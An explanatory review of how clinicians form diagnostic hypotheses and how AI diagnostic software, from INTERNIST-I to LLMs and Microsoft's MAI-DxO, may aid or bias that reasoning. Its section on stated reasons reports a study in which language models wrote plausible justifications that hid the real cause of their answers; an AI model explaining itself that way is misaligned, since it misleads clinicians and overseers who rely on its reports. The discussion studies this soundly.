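# How AI decision support affects clinicians' diagnostic reasoning

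## How clinicians form and test diagnostic hypotheses

Diagnostic decision support is software that advises a clinician about a particular patient. Some programs list the diseases that could explain a set of symptoms, while others estimate the patient's risk of one disease or recommend the next test. Such systems have existed for about half a century. The newest kind uses a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and answers in ordinary language, like the models behind ChatGPT. A doctor can type in a case and get a ranked list of diagnoses, with reasons, within seconds.

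By the time AI software suggests a diagnosis, the doctor has usually started thinking about the patient. A good suggestion may bring up a disease the doctor had overlooked, and a bad one may reinforce a mistaken idea. Either may spare the doctor the work of thinking the case through. How much a suggestion can influence the doctor depends on how far the doctor's reasoning has progressed when it arrives. Psychologists and medical teachers have studied that reasoning since the early 1970s, mostly in doctors working without software.

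### The first few minutes

A hypothetical patient, a woman of 67, comes to an emergency department short of breath, with pain on the right side of her chest that began the day before. She has had heart failure, a weakness of the heart's pumping, for some years. The doctor thinks of several explanations before asking a second question. Her heart failure may have worsened, or she may have pneumonia, a heart attack, a strained muscle between the ribs, or a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in an artery of the lung. These possibilities form the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings, usually ranked by likelihood or danger.

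*Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005) reports that doctors studied by two research groups formed several hypotheses within a few minutes, then gathered information to rule these in or out. A speaker in a University of Oxford (2013) teaching session on this research put the number of hypotheses at three to five. Many textbooks and teachers used to recommend a different order, in which the doctor collects a full set of facts before interpreting them. One of the two groups, Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka at Michigan State University, watched experienced clinicians and students examine standardised patients, people who present a set case, and asked them to think aloud. Their book *Medical Problem Solving* followed in 1978. The other group, at McMaster University in Canada, played doctors a videotape of their own consultation to help them recall what they had been thinking.

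In hypothesis-driven reasoning, a doctor forms possible diagnoses early and chooses questions and tests to tell them apart. A doctor who suspects a clot asks whether the patient has been on a long flight and looks for a swollen calf, while one who suspects heart failure asks how many pillows the patient sleeps on. The hypotheses therefore determine what the doctor learns, and a doctor who never thinks of a clot may never look at the calf.

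Most of the early studies used specialists, who might not have been typical. Barrows and colleagues (1982), in *The clinical reasoning of randomly selected physicians in general medical practice*, therefore picked 18 family physicians and 19 general internists at random and studied 62 of their encounters with simulated patients. These doctors also formed multiple hypotheses early and let them guide their questions. Early hypotheses are often right. In 119 primary care encounters analysed in *The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter* (1988), the patient's opening complaint alone produced the correct hypothesis in 78% of cases and the history produced it in another 16%, leaving 6% for everything that came after. Physical examination and quick laboratory tests added few correct hypotheses but did more to eliminate wrong ones. Early hypotheses are probably right less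 often for emergency patients, because primary care deals with many common complaints that have common causes.

The researchers were surprised to find that experts and novices went through much the same steps. According to Norman, experts generated no more hypotheses than novices, and no faster, but their hypotheses were better, and the accuracy of the early hypotheses strongly predicted the final diagnosis. Doctors also had no general talent for diagnosis that carried over from case to case. The correlation between a doctor's success on one problem and on the next was typically 0.1 to 0.3, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

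### Where hypotheses come from

Three to five hypotheses is a small number when medicine recognises thousands of diseases. Sprafka (1973), in *The Effect of Hypothesis Generation and Verbalization*, attributed the limit to short-term memory, which psychologists then thought could hold about seven items at once. A consultation soon yields more facts than that. A hypothesis lets the doctor group them, so that the woman's swollen ankles, poor sleep and enlarged heart become a single item, "heart failure". However, the doctor can easily forget facts that don't fit a hypothesis.

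Sprafka also tested whether instructions could change the habit. Thirty medical students worked through three paper cases. Some were told to form hypotheses early, some were told to withhold judgement until the end, and some were given no instructions. Neither the instructions nor when students actually formed their first hypothesis made a difference to their accuracy. With about ten students per group, the experiment could have detected only a large effect, but it does not support the idea that doctors would diagnose better by waiting to form hypotheses.

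Clinicians draw diagnostic hypotheses from memory. An illness script is a remembered pattern of a disease, which Norman describes as a story-like account of a typical case. The script for a pulmonary embolism might describe a person who has recently been immobile or had an operation and suddenly becomes breathless, with a fast pulse and pain that sharpens on breathing in. Charlin (2000), in *Scripts and Medical Diagnostic Knowledge*, credits Feltovich and Barrows with bringing the idea into medicine. According to a University of Washington teaching text, clinicians add diseases whose scripts match the patient to the differential diagnosis, sometimes almost automatically and sometimes only after conscious effort. Clinicians also draw on individual cases. A clinician who has seen a particular rash before may recognise it in another patient by its likeness to the first, without being aware of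 making the comparison.

Dual-process theory generalises this contrast, distinguishing fast, largely unconscious pattern recognition from slow, step-by-step analysis. Elstein and Schwarz (2002), in *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making*, applied the contrast to the Michigan State findings and gave up part of the original account. They thought experienced doctors probably test hypotheses explicitly only in difficult cases and recognise the rest. Christine McGuire, a specialist in medical assessment, had gone further in 1985. In a passage that *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition* reprints, McGuire doubted that diagnoses which "pop" into a doctor's head should be called hypotheses, since the process looks more like matching a pattern to a template. The doctor can use both processes with our patient, first recognising a clot as a possible diagnosis and then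 testing whether it is the right one.

Researchers disagree about whether fast thinking causes most diagnostic mistakes. The view that it does is appealing because a quick impression is a guess, and a careful doctor should check it. *You Only Find What You Look for*, a 2021 case report, states that close to 75% of diagnostic errors in internal medicine involve cognitive bias, and lists relying on impressions over systematic analysis as one source of this bias. The 2021 paper *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure* likewise argues that diagnostic failure depends more on how physicians think than on anything else.

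On balance, the case against fast thinking looks overstated. In one study in Norman's review, doctors and students diagnosed by recognition, by a decision tree learned for the complaint, or by testing hypotheses. Recognition and decision trees were more strongly associated with accurate diagnosis than hypothesis testing was. This does not prove that speed helps, because people recognise the cases they know well and labour over the ones they do not. It does suggest that knowledge matters more than pace, as Elstein and Schwarz also concluded. For example, a doctor who does not know the less typical forms of pulmonary embolism will not identify them by thinking for longer. Martínez and Martínez (2026) also point out, in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, that a doctor can reason deliberately and still gather evidence for one side only.

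### Weighing a finding

Suppose the doctor judges that one in ten patients like this woman has a clot in the lung. That 10% is the prior, or pretest, probability. The doctor then finds that one of her calves is swollen and must decide how much to change the estimate.

Bayes' rule gives the answer, and it is simplest in odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, one patient with the disease for every nine without it. The strength of the finding is its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the finding occurs in patients with the disease than in patients without it. The rule is then a single multiplication:

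odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

Suppose, for illustration, that a swollen calf is five times as common in patients with a clot as in those without. Finding one raises the odds of a clot from 1:9 to 5:9. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the two, which is now 5 ÷ (5 + 9), or about 36%.

The probability rises less than most people expect from such a strong finding because the clot was unlikely to begin with. The same calf finding would have raised a prior of 1% only to about 5%, but a prior of 50% to 83%. At 36%, a clot is too likely to dismiss, so the doctor orders a scan. If a positive scan has a likelihood ratio of 20, the odds become 100 to 9, a probability of about 92%. The clot is now the working diagnosis, which the doctor treats but remains ready to revise. A negative scan with a likelihood ratio of 0.1 would have lowered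 the probability to about 5%, and the doctor would have returned to the list of possible diagnoses. Multiplying in this way assumes that each finding adds independent evidence, so two signs that always appear together should count only once.

Elstein and Schwarz thought that probably only a minority of doctors used Bayes' rule in daily practice, and they treated it as a standard for judging reasoning rather than a description of it. By that standard, a doctor can misjudge the starting probability of a disease or the strength of each finding as evidence. Vivid cases distort the starting probability because people overestimate how common something is when they remember it easily. A close resemblance to a textbook picture also distorts it if the doctor forgets how rare the disease is. When a case resembles two diseases equally, the more common one is more likely.

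### How the process fails

Suppose the same woman arrives again, but this time the nurse at the front desk has typed "short of breath, heart failure" as the reason for her visit instead of just "short of breath". Her heart failure is already in her records, but the added words may still affect the doctor's diagnosis through anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first answer or figure one meets.

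Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, looked for this effect in 108,019 emergency visits to US Veterans Affairs hospitals between 2011 and 2018. All the patients had heart failure and came in short of breath, and the nurse's entry mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of the visits. Ly and colleagues adjusted for severity of illness and several risk factors for clots, and in effect compared visits to the same physician. When the entry mentioned heart failure, doctors tested 8.8% of patients for pulmonary embolism, compared with 13.4% otherwise, and the tests they did order came about 15 minutes later. They also ordered the blood test that checks for worsening heart failure more often, in 78.0% of visits compared with 71.1%.

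Over the next 30 days, about the same share of patients in both groups turned out to have a clot (1.2% and 1.1%). A lower risk of clots therefore doesn't explain why doctors looked for them less often when a nurse had mentioned heart failure.

The results on testing are firmer than those on missed clots. The entry mentioned heart failure in only about 4,400 visits, and doctors diagnosed a clot in the emergency department in 0.05% of those visits (unadjusted), or about two patients. Ly and colleagues also acknowledge that patients may have told both the nurse and the doctor that their heart trouble had returned, in which case the doctors were responding to the patient rather than to the entry. The sample was also 97.5% male. Still, the study is unusually large for one of real patients, in a field that relies on vignette studies, experiments in which clinicians diagnose written cases.

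Elstein and Schwarz report that people adjust too little from their starting point (anchoring), but also that they give more weight to information that comes late in a case than to information that comes early. These tendencies have opposite effects, so the first fact does not always have the most influence. A doctor's first *interpretation* does seem to last, because it changes how the doctor reads later information.

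Kostopoulou, Russo, Keenan and colleagues (2012) isolated that change in an experiment reported in *Information distortion in physicians' diagnostic judgments*. They gave 102 physicians three patient scenarios, each with two competing diagnoses. The opening information favoured one diagnosis, and a series of neutral findings followed. The physicians rated how far each finding supported either diagnosis. A comparison group of 36 other physicians rated the same findings in random order, without the patient scenarios. The physicians who had read the opening information saw the neutral findings as support for the diagnosis they already preferred, and the more strongly they believed in it, the more they distorted the findings. Physicians with more than ten years in practice distorted them less than their juniors did.

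The effect on a single finding can be slight and still add up. A neutral finding has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should leave the odds alone. If our doctor reads three neutral findings in a row as though each had a ratio of 2, the odds of the favoured disease go from 1 to 9 up to 8 to 9. A 10% suspicion has become 47% on no evidence at all. (Those ratios are invented, and larger than anyone should assume for a practising doctor.)

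In *Information search and information distortion in the diagnosis of an ambiguous presentation*, Kostopoulou, Mousoulis and Delaney (2009) gave 84 family doctors a scenario similar to this woman's case. Some features suggested a heart problem, others suggested a strained muscle or joint, and one was ambiguous. The heart problem could have killed the patient, so the safe course was to keep considering it, but 47 of the doctors (56%) diagnosed only a strained muscle or joint.

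Premature closure means accepting a diagnosis before adequately testing the alternatives. *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis* lists it among the common causes of diagnostic error. An early example comes from a study by the Michigan State group, described by Sprafka, in which 15 physicians worked through four written cases, one of which opened with an attractive but wrong diagnosis. The physicians who solved that case reached the right hypothesis late. The others never thought of it, and they collected a narrower range of information. The evidence is thin, with only 15 physicians and one such case, but it does concern a diagnosis that was suggested to physicians rather than one they came up with themselves.

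Collecting the right facts does not guarantee that a clinician will use them. Sprafka mentions a physician who had decided that a patient's illness was hysterical rather than physical. The physician then asked the routine questions and got answers that counted against this diagnosis, but never used them to test it.

Anchoring, distorted reading and premature closure overlap, and reviewers have considerable freedom in choosing which of them to blame for a failed case. Martínez and Martínez cite a vignette study in which even specialists in diagnostic error often disagreed about which biases a case showed. Counts of how often each bias occurs in failed cases are therefore best treated as rough estimates. The experiments with a comparison group are better evidence that the effects exist, but they cannot be used to estimate how many patients are harmed.

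### How often diagnosis goes wrong

A widely repeated estimate is that doctors misdiagnose somewhat more than one case in ten. *You Only Find What You Look for*, a 2021 case report, gives nearly 15%, a figure that comes from earlier work and is only a rough guide for 2026. Any such estimate depends on whether researchers count a late diagnosis as a wrong one and on which patients they study. For example, the rate will differ between a clinic that mostly sees sore throats and an emergency department that mostly sees chest pain.

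The share of errors caused by faulty reasoning is even harder to measure. The same report's figure of 75% for internal medicine covers errors to which cognitive bias contributed, but a missing test result or a gap in knowledge may also have contributed to those errors. Elstein and Schwarz warned in 2002 that nobody had established how common the errors they catalogued were. They added that psychologists study mistakes because mistakes are informative, and that expert reasoning is very likely right in most cases. If doctors are right more than 80% of the time, software that often disagrees with them could lead them to abandon many correct diagnoses.

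### What an outside suggestion could change

The doctor treating the woman in the emergency department might get a suggestion from a colleague, a nurse's note or a program. If the suggestion is pulmonary embolism and the doctor had not thought of it, it adds a hypothesis to the list. Help is probably most useful at this point because the early hypotheses strongly predict the final answer, so researchers have run trials in which doctors see a list of diagnoses before they begin their own enquiries.

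Adding a diagnosis to the list also changes what the doctor looks for, so the doctor now examines the calf. A suggestion of "heart failure" steers doctors away from the other disease in the same way. In the veterans' records, doctors ordered more tests for the disease named in the note and fewer for the one it omitted.

A suggested diagnosis may also change how much weight a doctor gives each finding. Her fast pulse fits a clot, pneumonia and heart failure about equally, but a doctor who has just read one of those diagnoses is liable to count the pulse as evidence for it. A suggestion that comes with a fluent paragraph of reasons may persuade the doctor more than its evidence warrants. Elstein and Schwarz describe research in which people judged an event more probable when they read a longer description of it, even though the short and long versions referred to the same thing.

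Finally, a suggestion can change when the doctor stops looking for other diagnoses. A suggestion that disagrees with the working diagnosis may restart a search that ended too early, while one that agrees may end the search. The doctor will then feel that two independent judgements agree, even if both rest on the same first line of the nurse's note. Researchers call it automation bias when a doctor accepts a machine's advice without checking it enough.

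## How diagnostic software reaches its answer, and where its steps differ from a clinician's

A program and a doctor can both conclude, by different steps, that the breathless woman probably has a clot in her lung. The doctor thought of a clot within minutes, asked about it and looked at her calf. The program may have added up points for a list of findings, put her age and blood results through a formula, or written a paragraph one word at a time. Those steps affect which mistakes the program is likely to make and how easily the doctor can spot them.

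Diagnostic programs fall into four broad kinds. Knowledge-based generators compare a patient's findings with stored descriptions of diseases. Classifiers turn a fixed set of measurements into a label or score. LLMs answer from a written description of the case. The fourth and newest kind asks questions and orders tests in sequence, so it works most like a doctor.

### Matching findings to stored diseases

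The earliest successful programs dealt with a single complaint. In 1972 de Dombal's group in Leeds reported that a program for abdominal pain was right in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor who saw the patient. At about the same time, a group at the University of Pittsburgh began building INTERNIST-I, which was meant to cover all of internal medicine.

A doctor using INTERNIST-I entered findings from the program's own vocabulary, including findings the patient did not have. For every disease, the program held a list of findings with two numbers attached to each. The evoking strength rated how strongly the finding suggested the disease, and the frequency rated how often patients with the disease had it. The two can differ widely. Most patients with a clot in the lung are breathless, so the frequency is high, but breathlessness has so many other causes that its evoking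 strength is low. A third number, the import, rated how badly a finding needed explaining, whatever the disease. The program then scored each disease roughly as follows:

score = findings the disease explains − expected findings that are absent − findings it leaves unexplained

The evoking strength set the size of the first term in a disease's score, the frequency set the second, and the import set the third. The program ranked the diseases by score and prompted the user for further findings to distinguish between the highest-ranked ones. The scores were not probabilities, and they were calculated from physicians' estimates on coarse scales, but a doctor could check every step.

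INTERNIST-I's successor, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), was sold from about 1989 until the early 2000s. DXplain, which Massachusetts General Hospital has developed since the mid-1980s, scores diseases in a similar way and suggests findings that would support or rule out the leading ones. It now covers 2,690 diseases and 6,175 findings. Isabel, which dates from 1999, lets a clinician paste in a case description and searches medical texts for diseases that match it. In tests, Isabel's list has included the correct diagnosis more than 90% of the time, though not necessarily near the top.

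Randolph Miller and Fred Masarie, who had worked on INTERNIST-I and QMR, had doubts about how doctors were supposed to use these programs. Their 1990 editorial, *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, described a model in which the doctor gives the program the facts of the case and waits for a diagnosis. They objected that this makes the doctor a passive bystander, although the doctor knows far more about the patient than anyone can enter into a program. They wanted the doctor to direct the work and use the software for whichever part needed help. QMR partly allowed this, since doctors could also use it as an electronic textbook. The same objection applies to a doctor who pastes a case into a chatbot and asks what the patient has.

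### Turning measurements into a score

Hospitals run classifiers in the background to flag patients who may have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and eye clinics use them to find diabetic damage in photographs of the retina. Developers choose the inputs in advance and fit the classifier to past patients whose outcomes they know. One of the simplest methods, logistic regression, computes

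log odds of disease = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where each x is 1 if the patient has a feature and 0 if not, and the fitting sets a and the b's. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying odds, so a feature with a b of 1.6 multiplies the odds by about 5, as the swollen calf did earlier. The difference from multiplying likelihood ratios by hand is that the method fits all the weights together, which stops two overlapping findings from counting twice. A neural network, the usual choice for images, combines its inputs in more complicated ways, and no single number then gives the weight of a finding.

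A classifier built for one disease outputs a label or a number for that disease only. If it puts a patient's risk of a clot at 36%, the doctor learns nothing about whether the patient is having a heart attack.

### Continuing a text

An LLM starts with text, such as a few lines the doctor has typed or pages copied from the patient's record. It divides the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers, which developers set by training the model to predict text and then by rewarding good answers. Reasoning models also write out intermediate steps before they answer.

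An LLM stores whatever it has learned about clots and fast pulses across billions of numerical parameters, not in a table of diseases, and no line of its code multiplies odds by a likelihood ratio. It will produce a ranked list or a single diagnosis, depending on which the doctor asks for. Because it usually selects each token partly at random, the same case can yield different answers on different runs.

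### Who chooses the facts

A doctor who suspects a clot looks for evidence of one. A classifier uses only the facts its developers chose in advance, and an LLM that answers from a pasted case has only what someone thought to write down. If the doctor never considered a clot and didn't examine the calf, the description won't include any findings from it. The LLM can still suggest a clot, but without the finding that would have pointed to it most clearly.

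Written notes leave out some of a clinician's reasoning as well as physical signs. Yi, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning in the Age of AI*, surveyed 39 physicians and interviewed clinicians about how they reason through cases. They describe the medical note as a compressed and selective account of that reasoning. Physicians said they follow a patient's course over many visits and reinterpret old findings as new ones arrive, while AI documentation tools mostly deal with one visit at a time. The survey is small, self-reported and concerned with note-writing tools, but a diagnostic LLM that reads the same notes will lack whatever they omit.

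Software can also treat a missing finding as a normal one. A doctor knows whether a patient's calf was normal or was never examined. INTERNIST-I could distinguish the two because doctors entered absent findings explicitly, but a classifier needs a value for every input, and its developers often fill a gap with a typical value. Suppose that 40% of patients with a clot have a swollen calf and 8% of patients without a clot do, which gives the likelihood ratio of 5 used earlier. A normal calf then has a likelihood ratio of 60 ÷ 92, or about 0.65. Software that treats an unexamined calf as normal would therefore lower the probability of a clot from 10% to about 7%.

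### Early lists and final answers

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-known evidence that LLMs handle the start of a case worse than the end. The researchers gave 21 LLMs 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, one stage at a time. At each stage the models answered questions that could have more than one correct option, first on the differential diagnosis and later on tests, the final diagnosis and treatment.

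The models did best on the final diagnosis. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where much of the team works, reports that every model was correct more than 90% of the time when it had all the relevant information. Failure rates on the differential diagnosis often exceeded 80%. Rao and colleagues conclude that LLMs settle on a single answer too soon, whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open and refine the list.

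The 80% figure is easy to misread, because a model failed a question unless it picked every correct option and no wrong one. If a model judges each of ten options in a differential question correctly 85% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right only 0.85¹⁰ of the time, or about 20%, and so fails 80% of such questions. It would be much less likely to fail a question with one correct answer. On a different measure, which seems to give credit for partly correct answers, the gap between final and differential diagnosis was about 21 percentage points, which is still a weakness but a much smaller one than the 80% figure suggests.

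No clinicians took the test, so it cannot show that doctors do better. In Kostopoulou's ambiguous chest pain case, more than half of the family doctors also settled on one harmless explanation.

Rao and colleagues tested models ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 4.5 Opus and from Gemini 1.5 to Gemini 3.0, along with Grok 3 and 4 and two DeepSeek models. All date from 2025 or earlier. Reasoning models averaged 0.76 on a combined score for all stages, compared with 0.67 for the others. The team left optional reasoning settings off, so the results show the models performing below their full capability.

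One of the 21, OpenAI's o1, had quite different results in another study. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes work by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, who used real emergency cases and graded diagnoses at three points between triage and admission. At triage, when least is known, o1 gave the right diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of 76 cases, against 55.3% for a physician. A model can evidently miss items on a list and still name the right disease early. The triage result is more relevant to our patient's doctor, who mainly needs someone to mention the clot.

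### Weighing each new finding

A script concordance test comes closer to hypothesis-driven reasoning than either of these studies. For each question, test-takers read a short case, a possible diagnosis and one new finding, then rate how the finding changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). A panel of experienced clinicians answers first, and the panel's most common answer earns full credit. Other answers earn partial credit in proportion to how many panellists chose them. If six panellists out of ten chose −1 and three chose 0, an answer of 0 earns half credit.

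In *Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning*, McCoy and colleagues (2025) tested a group of LLMs, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3, on 750 such questions. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at about 68%. The models matched or beat medical students on several of the tests but fell short of senior trainees and experienced doctors. The models overused the extreme ratings, and the reasoning models tended to avoid rating findings as neutral.

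Doctors who already favour a diagnosis also read too much into neutral findings, as in Kostopoulou's experiment, so the difference between doctors and the model is one of degree. The scoring also rewards agreement with a panel, which can be wrong, and the result may not hold for models released since. Still, it suggests that a model's account of what each finding contributes deserves less trust than its final diagnosis.

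Models can also give too little weight to a finding. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* classified 928 wrong answers that seven older LLMs gave to difficult cases with gastrointestinal symptoms. Almost none of the errors by the three stronger models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came from lack of knowledge. Most came from ignoring a key clue (72.9% of GPT-4o's errors) or misinterpreting one (54.7% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's). Sprafka's physician made much the same mistake by asking the right questions and never using the answers.

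Classifiers have a different problem with irrelevant facts, because they use anything that predicts the label. In *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, Sonna and Grastien (2026) trained classifiers on a survey of technology workers to predict who had sought mental health treatment. US citizenship was the feature that most often mattered to a positive answer in two of the three classifiers. Citizenship may well predict who seeks treatment, but a clinician would not consider it a symptom.

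Sonna and Grastien mainly examined whether classifiers rely on critical symptoms, meaning findings that would be enough by themselves for a clinician to make the diagnosis. For each patient with such a combination of findings, they checked whether the patient's other features were enough to guarantee the classifier's answer. If so, they counted the case as misaligned, since the classifier did not need the critical findings. They tested a small neural network and two simpler classifiers, none of them an LLM. All three classified every critical case correctly, but on breast tumour data, about 86% of these cases were misaligned for even the best classifier. On heart disease data, between 6% and 14% were misaligned, depending on the classifier.

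The breast result should carry little weight. Sonna and Grastien extracted the critical findings from the training data by looking for combinations that occurred only in positive cases, and no clinician chose them. The labels also appear to be reversed, because the dataset contains 357 benign tumours and 212 malignant ones, but the paper treats 357 as cancers. The sign it presents as decisive for cancer includes cell nuclei with few indentations, as one would expect in a benign tumour.

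The test is too strict in any case, because a doctor with two good reasons for a diagnosis would fail it. Sonna and Grastien propose a looser version that requires at least one sufficient set of reasons to include the critical findings. These problems with the test don't change the underlying point that a classifier can be right about every patient in a group while relying on features a clinician would not have used.

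### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

INTERNIST-I calculates its answer directly from points, and a logistic regression does so from weights, so a printout of those numbers explains the answer exactly. For more complex classifiers, developers often use methods that estimate how much each input contributed. Sonna and Grastien warn that these methods are approximate and can miss how inputs work together.

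An LLM generates the reasons for its diagnosis in the same way as the diagnosis itself, as text. Nothing in the process guarantees that those reasons describe what produced the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote plausible justifications that hardly ever mentioned the pattern. These were early models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, and the questions were not medical. A clinical equivalent would be a model that favours heart failure because the nurse's note mentioned it, but cites the patient's swollen ankles as its reason.

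Doctors, like LLMs, cannot fully report their own reasoning, particularly when they recognise a disease at a glance. But a clinician can ask a colleague why a clot seems unlikely, and the colleague can go back to the bedside to check. An LLM's rationale is best read as an argument to check against the patient's findings.

### A system that asks its own questions

Most of these complaints assume that the software receives a finished case. The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) starts with two or three sentences about the patient and has to find out the rest. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe how it works. A single LLM plays five roles, as if it were a panel of doctors:

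- One role keeps the three likeliest diagnoses, with probabilities, and revises them after each finding.
- Another picks up to three tests that would best tell those diagnoses apart.
- A challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and for tests that could prove it wrong.
- A fourth role argues for cheaper tests where they would do as well.
- The last checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

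After the roles debate, the system asks questions, orders tests or, if it is certain enough, commits to a diagnosis. This is close to hypothesis-driven reasoning written out, with a built-in guard against anchoring. But telling an LLM to revise probabilities by Bayes' rule does not guarantee that its probabilities will be consistent with the rule.

Nori and colleagues tested the system on 304 hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A second LLM, the gatekeeper, held the case file and released a finding only when the system or a physician asked for it. At first the gatekeeper replied "Not Available" if the file lacked a result, but this revealed which lines of enquiry were unlikely to lead to the diagnosis, so the team had it invent plausible results instead. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis.

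In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3, working alone, fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at an estimated cost of $3,431. From the first round, MAI-DxO, which added the panel to the same model, considered poisons available in a hospital. It asked about hand sanitiser, confirmed the answer with a blood test and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

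That case makes the panel look somewhat more useful than it was overall. Across all the cases, o3 was right 78.6% of the time without the panel and 81.9% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The average cost of tests fell more clearly, from $7,850 to $4,735 per case. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the panel. So an LLM that is allowed to ask questions can work through a case in sequence without the panel, which mainly reduces the cost of tests.

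Newer results appeared on 22 October 2026 in *Science* and in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard journal cases | 83% | 36% with references, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The emergency cases matter more for ordinary practice than the journal cases. Nori and colleagues acknowledged that none of the journal cases involved a healthy patient or a harmless complaint, so the 2025 test could not measure how often the system would find a disease that was not there. According to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the new cases came from a dataset of US emergency visits. The system did best with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and much of its improvement came from stronger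 underlying models.

The physicians were generalists working alone, while in practice a specialist or a team would usually handle cases as hard as the journal's. They also had no patient to look at, only a gatekeeper that answered their questions in tidy clinical language. These differences limit the comparison, but they do not easily account for the system's 33-point lead on typical cases, which it achieved while choosing its own questions and tests.

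### Which differences are inherent

MAI-DxO shows that software can form hypotheses and choose which facts to gather in pursuing them. INTERNIST-I already prompted users for further findings decades ago. When a chatbot answers at once from a pasted case, it does so because its makers and users set it up that way. Similarly, giving a single label is a feature of classifiers built for one disease. An LLM can keep and revise a list of possible diagnoses, although Rao's results suggest that the list needs checking.

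Missing findings are harder to deal with. Better software can prompt the user to check whether anyone examined the calf, but someone still has to examine it, and a program that relies on the record can't use a finding that nobody recorded. A doctor taking over the patient from the same notes would also lack that finding, but could go and examine the patient. Poor weighing of clues and neutral findings looks more like a fault of particular models, and the published tests mostly cover models that their makers have since replaced.

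The reasons that LLMs and other large neural networks give for a diagnosis can differ from the computation that produced it. Of the differences between diagnostic software and clinicians, this one comes closest to being inherent, although simpler programs do not have it. Asking for a more detailed explanation does not solve the problem, because the model generates the extra detail in the same way.

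None of this addresses Miller and Masarie's objection that the doctor becomes passive. A system that asks its own questions and orders its own tests can leave the doctor with even less to do than INTERNIST-I did. Microsoft's planned study at Beth Israel Deaconess will have patients use MAI-DxO directly and compare its assessments with those physicians reach independently. That should show how well the system performs with real patients, but not how doctors reason after seeing its answer.

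## What changes when the AI's suggestion comes before or after the clinician's own diagnosis

The doctor treating the breathless woman could see the AI's answer before recording a diagnosis (an AI-first workflow), or record a diagnosis and then compare it with the AI's (a clinician-first workflow). Research on diagnostic reasoning supports opposite predictions about which order is better.

One prediction is that the AI's suggestion helps more when it comes before the doctor's own diagnosis. If the AI suggests a blood clot at the start of the consultation, the suggestion can still influence what the doctor asks and examines. By the end, the doctor may have settled on heart failure.

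The other prediction is that doctors will do better if they make their own diagnosis first, because an early suggestion of "heart failure" from the program could anchor them, as the nurses' notes seem to have done in the veterans' hospitals. A doctor who has already written "probably a clot" has an independent opinion to compare with the program's.

Both effects could occur in the same consultation. An early suggestion would then help more than a late one when it is right and do more harm when it is wrong.

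### A list before the first question

Kostopoulou, Lionis and colleagues (2015), in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of family physicians*, describe two trials of early suggestions, first in England and then in Greece. In the English trial, 297 GPs (family doctors) each diagnosed nine simulated patients online. The patients had chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness, and in every case a more common disease could explain some of the symptoms. One had a pulmonary embolism that looked like a chest infection. Each GP read a short record and the reason for the visit, then asked any questions they liked. A researcher on the phone picked the answers from a prepared set and displayed them on the GP's screen.

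One group worked unaided. A second group saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking any questions. The researchers made the lists by entering each patient's background and main complaint into DXplain, and two GPs checked the output. The lists averaged 17 diagnoses in random order, always included the right one, and stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds. A third group worked unaided until they had entered a diagnosis and a plan. They then saw the diagnoses that their questions had not yet ruled out, and could ask more questions or change their minds.

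Unaided GPs were right in 63% of cases, GPs with the early list in 69%, and GPs with the late list in 65%. The odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.31 times as high with the early list as without a list. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 1.03 to 1.66. For the late list, the ratio was 1.10, with an interval of 0.88 to 1.37, which includes 1, meaning no effect. The six-percentage-point gain from the early list amounts to one extra correct diagnosis for about every 17 patients, and it did not vary detectably with the difficulty of the case.

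These results are stronger evidence that an early list helps than that a late one doesn't. The two list groups differed by only four points, and the researchers compared each with the unaided group, not with each other. A real program's list also might not include the right diagnosis.

The Greek trial gave the same cases to 150 family physicians. The early list raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of 1.67, and combining the results from both countries gave a factor of 1.40 (1.13 to 1.67). In both countries, physicians who got the late list rarely changed the diagnosis they had already entered, which would explain why the late list had so little effect.

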